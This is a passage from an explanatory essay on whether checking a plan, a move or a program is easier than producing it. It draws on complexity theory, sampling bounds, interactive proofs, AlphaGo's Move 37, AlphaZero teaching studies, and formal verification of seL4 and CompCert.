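When plans can contain loops, checking a plan and finding one fall in the same complexity class. Littman and colleagues prove this with a world that simulates a computer with limited memory. The only action advances the computer by one step, and the plan is to repeat that action until the computer accepts its input. The planner has nothing to choose, so the only difficulty is predicting what the plan will do. Unlike Wentworth's halting program, a computer with limited memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so the checker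 can always find the answer, though doing so may take exponentially many steps. The time the two tasks take can still differ by a polynomial factor, which in practice may be the difference between a minute and a year.

All the results in the table limit the plan's size. This limit makes a big difference to the planner:

- In an explicit model, removing it makes planning easier. A plan that can respond to every state separately takes only polynomial time to find, whereas a short plan has to use the same action in different situations, and choosing those actions well is hard.
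- In a compact model, removing it makes planning much harder. The problem becomes complete for EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, so no polynomial-time method exists. Some worlds have good plans that are too long to write down.
- If the planner also can't observe the whole state and the plan may run forever, no algorithm can always decide whether a good enough plan exists. Evaluating any particular plan that someone has managed to write down remains in PSPACE, so here the gap between checking and finding is as wide as it could be.

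These results all concern the worst case. Littman and colleagues mention early experiments in which random PP problems behaved much like random NP problems, which gave them some hope that shortcuts for NP problems would work for plans too.

### Plans that leave something open

Many real plans let the people carrying them out choose the order of some steps. A sand-castle plan might call for three digs and two attempts at the castle, with at least two digs before each attempt. If the builder digs three times and then tries twice, the chance of success is 0.656. If the last dig comes between the attempts, the chance is 0.672. The average over the permitted orders is 0.661.

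In an explicit model, calculating this average is PP-complete, while finding a plan whose average is above a given threshold is only NP-complete. So, assuming the classes differ, checking a given plan can be harder than finding a good one. If a plan's average is above the threshold, at least one of its permitted orders must be too, and that order is a fixed sequence, which is easy to evaluate. The planner therefore only needs to consider fixed sequences, but a checker may be given a plan that leaves the order open.

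A checker can avoid the hard calculation by accepting only fixed sequences, and this does not lower the achievable chance of success. Christiano suggested the same remedy, asking for something clearer, for a pile of sand whose height is in doubt.

A similar rule helps with hierarchical plans, which break a large task into smaller ones until they reach single actions. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Brand, Ganian and colleagues, 2024) studies how hard it is to check that a list of actions carries out the tasks in such a hierarchy. For example, one crew may have to dig a trench and then fill one, while another has to fill one and then dig one. The schedule "dig, fill, fill, dig" does both jobs, but "dig, dig, fill, fill" doesn't, because the second crew would have to dig before it had filled anything.

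With two crews, this is easy to see. With many crews and long lists, the check is NP-complete, even if there are only two kinds of action and neither has any preconditions or effects. Brand and colleagues identify some easy cases. If there is a single list in a fixed order, the checker compares it with the schedule line by line. If the tasks can come in any order, the checker only needs to count them.

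But for simple networks like these crews' lists, NP-completeness also means that a certificate exists. If the planner labels each action with its crew, the checker can confirm the whole schedule in one pass. The planner usually knows these assignments already, so the check is hard mainly because the schedule omits them.

Some plans have to work from every possible starting state, because nobody can find out which one is real. *Answer Set Planning* (Son, Pontelli and colleagues, 2022) describes a suitcase with two latches, each with its own key, which is unlocked when both latches are up. Suppose a traveller in the dark doesn't know the position of either latch or which keys they are holding. These four unknown facts give 16 possible starting states. The plan "get key 1, open latch 1, get key 2, open latch 2" works from all of them, and a checker can confirm this without testing each one,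 because every step has the same result from any starting state.

If the plan leaves out "get key 1", one starting state in which the traveller doesn't hold that key is enough to reject it. Every bad plan has a short disproof like this, at least when the actions are predictable. But a good plan must work from every starting state, and 60 unknown facts give about a billion billion of them, so there may be no short proof that it works. According to *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014), verifying such plans remains hard even when their length is limited.

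Finding a plan that works from every start is harder still, because the planner must determine whether any such plan exists, rather than check a given one. *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* (Eiter, Faber and colleagues, 2001) calls these plans secure and compares them with ordinary plans, which need only one favourable course of events. With no limit on plan length, deciding whether an ordinary plan exists is PSPACE-complete, while deciding whether a secure plan exists is complete for NEXPTIME, a class that allows exponentially long guesses and exponential time to check them.

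### Estimating the chance by simulation

The answer to a PP question can depend on a single assignment, so the checker may have to distinguish a probability of exactly one half from one that is larger by $2^{-60}$. Approving a water supply doesn't require that precision, and a checker who accepts an estimate has a much easier task.

The usual method is to simulate the plan many times. A program draws a random outcome for each uncertain event, follows the plan to its end and records whether it reached the goal. The share of successful runs is the estimate. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, describe a bound proved by Okamoto in 1959 on how many runs are enough. For the estimate to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability, except with probability $\delta$, it suffices to make

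$$k \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

independent runs. For a margin of plus or minus 0.01 at 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $\delta$ is 0.05, which gives about 18,400 runs. If each takes a second, one computer finishes in about five hours.

The formula doesn't include the number of states, so a city with $2^{60}$ possible states needs no more runs than the sand castle, although each run takes longer. The formula also gives more runs than necessary. Budde and colleagues recommend an older method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, which needs a little under 10,000 runs for the same guarantee.

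Simulation also restores much of the checker's advantage. Suppose a planner wants to compare a million plans and be 95% confident that every estimate is within 0.01. By the same bound, with the risk of error divided among the plans, the planner needs about 87,500 runs per plan, or nearly 90 billion in all. The checker needs only about 18,400 because it evaluates a single plan.

The checker has to use new runs. Suppose a planner simulates a thousand plans a hundred times each, and every plan has a 50% chance of success. The plan with the best results will typically succeed in about 66 runs. The planner will pick that plan and may report the 66% success rate in good faith. A checker who repeats the simulation with fresh random numbers will get a figure close to 50%.

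Ruling out rare disasters takes many more runs. If a disaster has probability $p$ in each run, the chance of seeing none in $k$ runs is $(1-p)^k$. This falls to 5% when $k$ is about $3/p$, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 18,400 runs without a disaster, the checker can be 95% confident only that its probability is below about 1 in 6,100. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a disaster, or 35 days at one second each. If one disaster occurs during those runs, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million.

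Budde and colleagues found that many simulation tools calculate their margins of error with methods that miss the true value more often than the stated confidence level allows. The textbook formula is especially bad for rare events. When no run has failed, it gives a failure probability of zero with a margin of zero, however few runs there were. Another common mistake is to stop simulating as soon as the margin looks narrow enough, which also makes the stated confidence too high.

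Sampling doesn't help with every hard case in the table. Even a single run of a looping plan may take exponentially many steps, which can be too long to simulate. If a plan has to work from every starting state, a random sample of those states can easily miss the one from which it fails.

### Letting the planner prove the figure

The planner may have much more computing power than the checker, and the checker can use that power without trusting the planner. In an interactive proof, the checker asks a series of random questions, and each answer commits the planner to a claim that the checker can test with its next question. The planner always passes if it is truthful and almost always fails if it lies.

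Such interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, a result known as IP = PSPACE. The checker's work is polynomial even when the planner's is exponential. So the planner can prove to the checker the value of any plan in the table, including a looping one, and can also prove that no plan of a given size does better. An interactive proof can also establish a "no" answer to the puzzle with the weights. These proofs leave a tiny chance of error.

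The standard method is the sum-check protocol. To use it, the planner and checker first turn a probability into a count. Each dig in the sand-castle plan works like a coin toss. Let $x$ be 1 if the first dig succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $y$ be the same for the second. The builder has a moat if $x$ or $y$ is 1. The polynomial

$$g(x,y)=x+y-xy$$

equals 1 in exactly those cases and 0 otherwise. Its four values add up to $0+1+1+1=3$, so the chance of a moat is 3/4. A checker can add four numbers without help, but with 60 coin tosses there would be about a billion billion.

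The trick is to put numbers other than 0 and 1 into $g$. The two sides do all their arithmetic modulo a prime number, here 101, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. The proof that the total is 3 then goes as follows:

1. The planner adds up over $y$ only and sends the result as a formula in $x$, which is $g(x,0)+g(x,1)=x+1$. The checker puts in 0 and 1 and gets $1+2=3$, as claimed.
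2. The checker picks a random number for $x$, say 5. According to the planner's formula, the sum for $x=5$ is 6.
3. The planner sends a formula for $g(5,y)$, which is $5-4y$. The checker puts in 0 and 1 and gets $5+1=6$, which agrees.
4. The checker picks a random number for $y$, say 7. The planner's formula gives $5-28=-23$. The checker now calculates $g(5,7)=5+7-35=-23$ directly, and accepts.

Suppose instead that the planner claims a total of 4, which would mean that the moat is certain. The true formula $x+1$ would fail the first test, so the planner has to send a false one, such as $2x+1$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so the false formula almost certainly gives the wrong value at the checker's random number. At 5 it gives 11 instead of 6. The planner now has to show that $g(5,0)+g(5,1)=11$, and sends $5+y$ instead of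 $5-4y$. This passes the next test, since $5+6=11$. But at $y=7$ the formula gives 12, while $g(5,7)$ is $-23$, so the checker rejects the proof.

A false claim goes undetected only if one of the random numbers falls where a false line meets the true one. *SumCheck* (2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, shows that for a polynomial with $m$ variables, each appearing to at most the power $d$, the probability of this is at most $md/p$, where $p$ is the prime. In this example that limit is 2/101, or about 2%. With a prime near $2^{61}$, it would be less than one in a billion billion. The planner must not know the random numbers in advance, because a planner who knew that the checker would pick 5 could choose a false line that meets the true one there.

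With 60 coin tosses the protocol has 60 rounds instead of two. The checker does a little arithmetic in each round and evaluates the polynomial once at the end. Because the count is exact, the method works equally well for a one-in-a-million disaster and an ordinary failure, and doesn't need 3 million simulations.

For a long time the obstacle was the planner's work, because the textbook version has the planner go through every combination, which is infeasible for problems of realistic size. Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023), in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, built a version on decision diagrams, a compact way of storing logical formulas that existing tools already use to count solutions. Producing the proof takes time proportional to that needed to find the answer. In their experiments the checker's running time was negligible and the chance of accepting a wrong answer was at most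 one in ten billion, which repeating the check reduces further. By comparison, ordinary written proofs for hard logical problems can run to petabytes.

Couillard and colleagues tested their tool on standard logical problems, not on plans for cities. To use the method for a plan, someone has to write the entire world model as a formula, including every probability, and an engineer's unspoken experience can't be written that way. The proof establishes only what follows from the formula. If the sea is rougher than the model assumes, an unprotected castle might survive one time in eight instead of one in four. The plan "erect, erect, erect" would then work only 33% of the time, even though the proof correctly shows that it works 57.8% of the time in the model.

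## Judging moves one could not have found: chess and Go

The rules of chess and Go fit on a few pages, and both players can see the whole board, so a player who misjudges a move has all the facts and has only failed to look far enough ahead. In most real plans, that failure is mixed with ignorance about the world, so games are a good place to study it separately. Games also offer plenty of evidence, because for years computer programs have chosen moves that no person would have found, and strong players have had to work out whether those moves were good.

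In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike uses games as evidence that judging is easier than doing. He argues that any game worth watching must let most of the audience tell who won, who is ahead and who is playing brilliantly, but must be hard enough to play well that the best players stand out. Football fans look at the scoreboard, and fans of the computer game StarCraft look at each side's units and economy. Chess fans look at the pieces and their positions, though Leike admits that positions can be difficult to judge.

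The audience is doing three different things here, and they are not equally easy:

- Recognising a finished win. In chess this means confirming that the king is under attack and that no legal move ends the attack. A beginner can do it in a minute.
- Telling who is ahead. Counting the pieces gives a rough answer, but it is wrong whenever one side has given up pieces for a winning attack.
- Judging a single move before its effects appear. The current board isn't enough for this, as *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) points out. The judge has to compare what could happen after the move with what could happen after the alternatives.

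A councillor voting on a water plan has to judge a move before its effects appear.

### Why a winning move has no short proof

To prove that a chess move forces a win, a player needs an answer to every reply the opponent could make, then to every reply after that, and so on until checkmate. One line of play that ends in checkmate isn't enough, because the opponent might reply differently. If the opponent always has 30 legal replies, a forced mate in two moves has 30 lines to check, a mate in three has 900, and a mate in ten has about 20 trillion. Many of these lines reach the same positions, which saves some work, but usually not enough.

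A game isn't hard just because it has many possible moves. Fraenkel notes that even moderate-sized games of nim have more possible moves than chess, yet nim has a very easy winning strategy. In nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Suppose a player leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5. In binary these are 001, 100 and 101, and every column contains an even number of 1s. The opponent's next move changes a single heap, so it must leave an odd number of 1s in some column. The player can then always find a move that makes every column even again. An empty table is also even in every column, so the opponent can never take the last counter. A checker can therefore confirm a winning move in an enormous game of nim by counting the 1s in each column.

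No rule like this can work quickly for chess on boards of every size. In *Computing a perfect strategy for nxn chess requires time exponential in n* (1981), Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved that deciding whether White can force a win on an n×n board is complete for EXP. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983. Lichtenstein and Sipser had already shown in 1980 that Go is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE.

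So no polynomial-time method can find every forced win. If every forced win had a short certificate, NP would equal EXP. Complexity theorists don't expect that, but nobody has ruled it out. When a rule limits the game to a polynomial number of moves, the problem is in PSPACE, and a weaker checker could then verify a powerful program's claim of a forced win through an interactive proof.

### Certain but impossible to follow

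These theorems are about boards that grow without limit. On the ordinary board, when only a few pieces are left, a computer can simply work out the result of every position. The list of results is called an endgame tablebase, and a program builds it backwards from the end of the game:

1. Mark every position in which the player to move is checkmated as lost.
2. Mark a position as won if the player to move has a move that leaves the opponent in a lost position.
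3. Mark a position as lost if every legal move leaves the opponent in a won position.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. Every position still unmarked is a draw.

If the program also records the round in which it marked each position, the table shows how many moves a win takes with best play. Six given pieces can stand on the board in up to $64^6$ ways, or about 69 billion. *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames* describes such a program and gives the best play from a position that takes 243 moves to win.

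A grandmaster could replay those moves and confirm that each is legal and that the last one wins. But to see for themselves why the tenth move was better than the alternatives, they might have to look more than 230 moves ahead. The position after the tenth move may look no better than the one before it, and another move that looks just as good may give up the win.

The table still leaves no doubt that the move is right. A checker can test one entry by looking at its neighbours, since a position won in 243 moves must have a move to a position that the opponent loses in 242. But the neighbours need checking too, and checking the whole table takes about as much work as building it. A sceptic would do better to read the program, which is short, or to write another one and compare the tables. Carlsmith distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it, and judging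 the process works well here because it is simple and the rules of chess are not in dispute.

### Move 37

No such table exists for a full game of Go, in which two players place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players call this diagonal placement a shoulder hit and normally play it closer to the edge.

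The forum post *What was so great about Move 37* describes how the commentators first suspected a misclick, then could not understand the move, then called it a known bad move, and finally accepted it. The post adds that a commentator's judgment normally goes unchallenged because nobody stronger is there to correct it. European champion Fan Hui, who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the year before, also found the move odd at first and then beautiful.

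AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. That probability describes how unusual the move was, and a terrible move could have had the same probability. To judge whether a move was good, AlphaGo used a separate neural network, which Google DeepMind describes as predicting the winner of the game.

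The benefit took much longer to appear on the board. In *AlphaGo Don't Care*, a blog post from the day of the game, Kierulf (2016) noted that AlphaGo ended up with 10 points of territory in that area. Lee resigned after 211 moves.

But the win doesn't prove that move 37 was good. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, another blog post, points out that the move did not decide the game and that one expert commentary had Lee ahead for several stretches after it. Late in the game, Lee had only a minute for each move and seemed to make mistakes for lack of time. AlphaGo's evaluation reportedly showed a steady advantage during that phase, and the post asks who but AlphaGo could now check the commentators' opinions. Lee himself recalled never feeling in the lead, even at the beginning, according to American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016).

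Some of the world's best players, with the whole board in front of them, disagreed about who was ahead. This counts against Leike's claim, at least for games between players stronger than the audience. Part of the trouble was that the commentators and AlphaGo used different criteria. Commentators thought AlphaGo's move 167 was a blatant mistake because it seemed to give Lee a chance. But AlphaGo was built to maximise its probability of winning, whatever the margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points, which looks like an error to anyone counting territory.

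Better evidence for move 37 came from a later program, KataGo. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have exchanged one pair of moves elsewhere and then played the same move. This evidence doesn't depend on how Lee handled the clock, but KataGo also learned largely by playing against itself, so it could share some of AlphaGo's mistakes.

AlphaGo lost the fourth game after answering a brilliant move by Lee with a mistake at move 79, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*. Leike notes that superhuman Go programs have had simple weaknesses that people could exploit, so a program's overall strength does not guarantee that each of its moves is good.

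### What professionals learned from stronger programs

People may still get better at judging such moves after seeing enough of them. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of this in more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. In each position, the Go program KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the player's. If KataGo's move won 55% of the time and the player's won 52%, the player scored 97 out of 100. The analysis used 10,000 simulated game patterns for every move, or 58 billion in all.

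The quality of human Go play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. Players also left known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before 2016, the first move outside a known sequence was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards the gap was 0.09 points, because these new moves had improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

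Shin and colleagues tested whether players were just memorising the programs' moves. About 60% of the players' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, yet moves 21 to 50 also got better. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line, which a player relying on memory would have found hardest.

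The timing alone can't show that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players that also summarises research on Go, describes a natural experiment that provides stronger evidence. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

The study is only indirect evidence about checking, because it measured how well people chose moves, not how well they judged someone else's. KataGo also did the scoring, so if players had copied one of its errors, the study would have counted it as progress. The players also remained far behind AI. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings.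 No human has exceeded 3,900, so by the usual formula the best human would win fewer than one game in a thousand against it.

### Teaching grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach people AlphaZero's ideas directly. The program had learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The researchers compared the lines of play it selected with lines it had searched and rejected, and looked for patterns in its internal numbers that consistently separated the two. They treated each such pattern as a candidate concept.

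They then tried to teach the candidates to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and discarded 97.6% of them. They also removed 27.1% of the rest because human games could account for them at least as well as AlphaZero's own.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part in the human study. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions with its calculations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts, without ever being told what the concepts were.

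| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | Solved afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, worse on two and the same on three.

One puzzle shows how little of a move's value may be visible when a player makes it. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead put the bishop on g5, where a black pawn attacked it by advancing one square to h6, and the bishop retreated to e3. The detour's only immediate effect was to move Black's pawn. Three moves later, White lets Black take the queen in return for a knight and a bishop, and comes out ahead because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king. If the pawn had stayed on h7, the same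 sacrifice would lose.

Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. The study had only four participants and no comparison group that studied other puzzles, and answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's. The grandmasters may also have merely learned from the first round to expect strange moves. Even so, after seeing worked solutions, some of the best players in the world still missed more than half of the new puzzles.

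### Whether explanations help

The grandmasters had to find the idea in the calculations, but most people who approve plans would want an explanation in words. According to *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), a good explanation has to analyse the alternatives, because recommending a good move doesn't by itself show why it is better than the others.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested explanations on online workers who knew the rules of chess. The workers practised on up to ten easy puzzles, and a program recommended the right move when they made a mistake. One group received no explanations, another received empty ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous," and a third received useful ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." All three groups then tried five new puzzles without help.

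On the new puzzles, workers who had received useful explanations scored 0.129 on average, where fewer moves and less time meant a higher score. Those with empty explanations scored 0.102, and those with none scored 0.110. Only the difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant, and the analysis left out more than 40% of the attempts because they were unfinished, too slow or full of errors. During practice, the group with empty explanations had done best.

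The workers did not rate the useful explanations as more explanatory than the empty ones, and all three groups were about equally satisfied. A councillor may therefore feel well informed after reading a planner's reasons without having learned anything that helps to judge the plan. In the study, the researchers wrote the explanations and the puzzles were simple, so the useful explanations were at least true.

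Even that is uncertain when an AI writes the explanation. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) used 200 endgame puzzles to test whether language models' explanations contained the reasons for their moves. If they did, a second model should be able to work out the chosen move from the explanation. It usually could, but mostly because the text gave the move away. After Parfenova removed these hints, the explanation was only slightly more useful than the board alone. Plausible explanations taken from other puzzles also made the second model less likely to choose the correct move, so a reader can be misled by reasoning unrelated to the position. The readers in this test were language models, and people might be misled more or less easily.

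An honest explanation may also be hard to write. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human ideas, such as control of the centre, inside a network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected these ideas with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which drive its best play. An explanation in ordinary chess terms may therefore leave out much of what led to the move.

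*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* offers a way to test explanations without trusting their author. Each explanation is a claim that something, such as a piece being trapped, becomes true after one move but not after another. The researchers then check whether the claim also holds in continuations they did not use to write it. Similarly, a council could ask a planner who says the river is safer than the reservoir to list what should be true in a dry year under one plan and false under the other.

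A correct judgement can also be useless to the person who receives it. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) found that chess programs' evaluations are often of limited practical use to human players. A position may be winning only for someone who can find the next ten moves. Similarly, a water plan that would be excellent if its designer ran the new treatment plant may be dangerous when the city's staff run it, because the plan depends on perfect operation.

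### What a game gives the checker

Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because new ideas are easier to validate there than at the frontiers of science or medicine. A game ends within hours with an undisputed result, and a program can play thousands more from the same position under the same rules. Researchers can therefore detect an average improvement of 0.6 percentage points, which is too small for a spectator to notice.

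People can accept a chess engine's verdict on moves they don't understand because they can test its strength by playing against it. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* used an engine to grade more than 215,000 moves by professional players. The paper describes this measure as imperfect but highly informative, because engines are so much stronger than any human.

A city can't test its planner this way. If a new water supply does well for twenty years, nobody can replay those years with the old reservoir to find out whether it would have done better.

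## Proving and testing software

How much work it takes to check code depends mostly on what the checker needs to establish, though people often cite code as an example of easily checked work.

### Five ways to check a program

Suppose a waterworks can draw from a river or a reservoir, and a short program controls a valve on each. The two valves must never be open together, or river water will flow into the reservoir. The program accepts three commands: switch to the river, switch to the reservoir, and shut down.

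The simplest check is to read the code. A reader may notice problems that no tool looks for, such as a missing command for emergencies. But readers get tired and see what they expect to see, so a review that finds no faults doesn't prove that the code has none.

Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right answers. A failed test proves that something is wrong, but passing shows only that the program works on that input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has $2^{64}$ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take about 585 years. Random tests drawn from ordinary use can put a likely upper bound on the failure rate, but not one low enough for flight software.

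Fuzzing tests software with huge numbers of random inputs. Usually the fuzzer only checks for crashes, so nobody has to supply the correct output for each input. It tries odd combinations that a person would be unlikely to think of, but it can't find a fault that its inputs never trigger.

Model checking goes through every state that a model of the program can reach. This is easy for two valves, which have only four combinations of open and closed. Sixty valves have about a billion billion, so tools need a compact way to store the states or a simpler model. A model checker either finds a sequence of commands that leads to the forbidden state or establishes that the model has no such sequence, though the real program may differ from the model.

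A full proof covers every input and every run. It often relies on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Suppose a program controls two valves that start closed. Two switching commands each close one valve before opening the other, and a shutdown command closes both. No command can leave both valves open, so they will never be open together, however long the program runs. A checker needs to examine only the three commands to confirm this. The proof assumes that a valve closes when the program tells it to.

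### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that if some programs have a certain property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs compute, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. Adding two numbers correctly is one such property. People sometimes take the theorem to mean that nobody can prove programs correct, but it only rules out an algorithm that works for every program.

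The halting problem rules out a program that can always tell whether another program adds two numbers correctly. Given any program $H$, we can write a new program that first runs $H$ and then adds two numbers. The new program adds correctly if $H$ halts and never outputs a sum if $H$ runs forever. A perfect checker for addition would therefore determine whether $H$ halts, which no algorithm can do for every $H$.

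The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but people can still prove that a particular program is correct, especially if its programmer wrote it to be easy to prove. The valve program is an example. If the programmer also supplies the proof, the checker only has to confirm each step, which a machine can do. The checker can also send back any program that comes without a proof, much as Christiano would send back a program that might never halt. Automatic tools get around the theorem by rejecting some correct programs or sometimes giving no answer.

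### Twenty person-years for 8,700 lines

A kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the computer. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described what they believed was the first full proof that a complete general-purpose kernel does what its specification requires.

They wrote an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel should do. They then built a prototype in Haskell, turned it into a more detailed specification, and rewrote the kernel by hand in C for speed. The proof shows that the detailed specification permits nothing the abstract one forbids, and that the C code does nothing the detailed specification forbids. The proof covers everything a user might do, including deliberate attacks. If its assumptions hold, the kernel cannot crash or get stuck in an endless loop.

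| Part of the project | Size | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines | 4 person-months |
| Haskell prototype | 5,700 lines | About 2 person-years |
| C code | 8,700 lines | 2 person-months |
| Proof, with its tools and libraries | 200,000 lines | About 20 person-years |

The proof would fill about 3,500 printed pages, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel. About 9 of the 20 person-years spent on the proof went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Even excluding those 9 person-years, the proof took five times as much work as designing and writing the kernel. Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a second kernel to take about 6 person-years.

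Checking the software was far harder for the team than writing it. The proof took years to produce, but it serves as a certificate that a customer can check easily by having a machine go through the steps again.

Student projects and an adaptation to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before the second stage of the proof began. The second stage exposed another 144. Most were simple, such as typos and misread specifications, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. None was a flaw in the underlying algorithms, because the first stage had already dealt with those.

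The 2009 proof left out some assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code. It also relied on the hardware being correct and on the compiler, the program that translates source code into processor instructions. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the proof to those instructions, so it no longer relied on the compiler. Even so, Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) note in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* that experts still disagree considerably about whether proofs are practical for ordinary software.

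### Where verified software still failed

Compilers are hard to test because the tester has to know what each compiled program should do. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, avoided this problem by comparing compilers with one another. Their fuzzer, Csmith, generates random C programs. A test system compiles each one with several compilers, runs the results and compares the outputs. If one compiler's output differs from the rest, that compiler is probably wrong.

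Comparing compilers' output on random programs works only if each program has a single correct meaning. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds where the compiler may choose. Most of Csmith's complexity comes from analysing each program during generation so that the program's result doesn't depend on any of these behaviours. In three years Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

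The compiler CompCert comes with a machine-checked proof that its translation is correct. In one test program, it translated a comparison so that −1 no longer counted as less than or equal to 1. That bug and five like it were in the part of CompCert that reads the source code, which the proof didn't cover. Two other bugs arose because the formal description of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number, so CompCert produced instructions that the processor couldn't represent. The next tool in the chain caught them.

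Yang and colleagues found no mistranslations in the parts of CompCert covered by the proof, though they found them in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no mistranslations at all, after about six years of processor time.

Proofs had a similar record in distributed systems, where several computers keep copies of the same data and have to agree even when messages get lost. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They found 16:

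- Eleven were in the unverified layer that connects the proved code to the network and the disk. One system assumed that a client's whole request would always arrive in a single read, and crashed when only part of it did.
- Two were in specifications. In one system, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the protection against carrying out the same request twice, and the system still passed verification. Its developers replied that they had never meant the specification to cover this.
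- Three were in the verification tools. When the program that searched for proofs crashed, one tool could report that everything had passed, even for a program that asserted something false.

They found no bugs in the protocols by which the computers reach agreement, although these are hard to get right and mature systems without proofs have many such bugs. So the proofs removed a large class of errors. The remaining errors were in the specification, the tools and the assumptions about the surroundings. In most cases, the code and specifications at the boundary of what was proved came to only a few hundred lines, so a checker with little time can start there. For the waterworks, that means asking whether a valve can stick or a worker can open it by hand before rechecking the three commands.

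### The dispute over proofs and machines

Computer scientists debated these limits long before anyone had verified a kernel. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process in which colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result in their own work. They said nobody would do this for proofs about programs, because those are too long and dull. Real programs also keep changing, so the proofs would soon be out of date.

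Machine checking has answered the first objection fairly well. The software behind the seL4 proof can write out every step for a small, independent program to check, so nobody has to read the proof's 200,000 lines. People still need to read and discuss the specification. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that a cynic might say the proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the abstract specification is a third of the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation, and much easier to think about.

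The second objection has held up better. Adding one simple request to seL4 took a day, and updating the proof took less than a week. But when the team added interrupts and several other large features, the proof needed another 1.5 to 2 person-years, about a third of the effort already spent on it.

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), arguing that no proof could guarantee a machine's behaviour. A program can be a piece of mathematics or something that makes a physical machine behave in a certain way. A proof can settle questions about the mathematics, but only observation can show what the machine will do, because a chip may overheat or differ from its manual.

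The article drew angry replies from defenders of verification. They said they had only claimed to prove that a program met its specification given a model of the machine, and they knew the model might be wrong. An engineer's calculations for a bridge have the same limitation, but people still rely on them.

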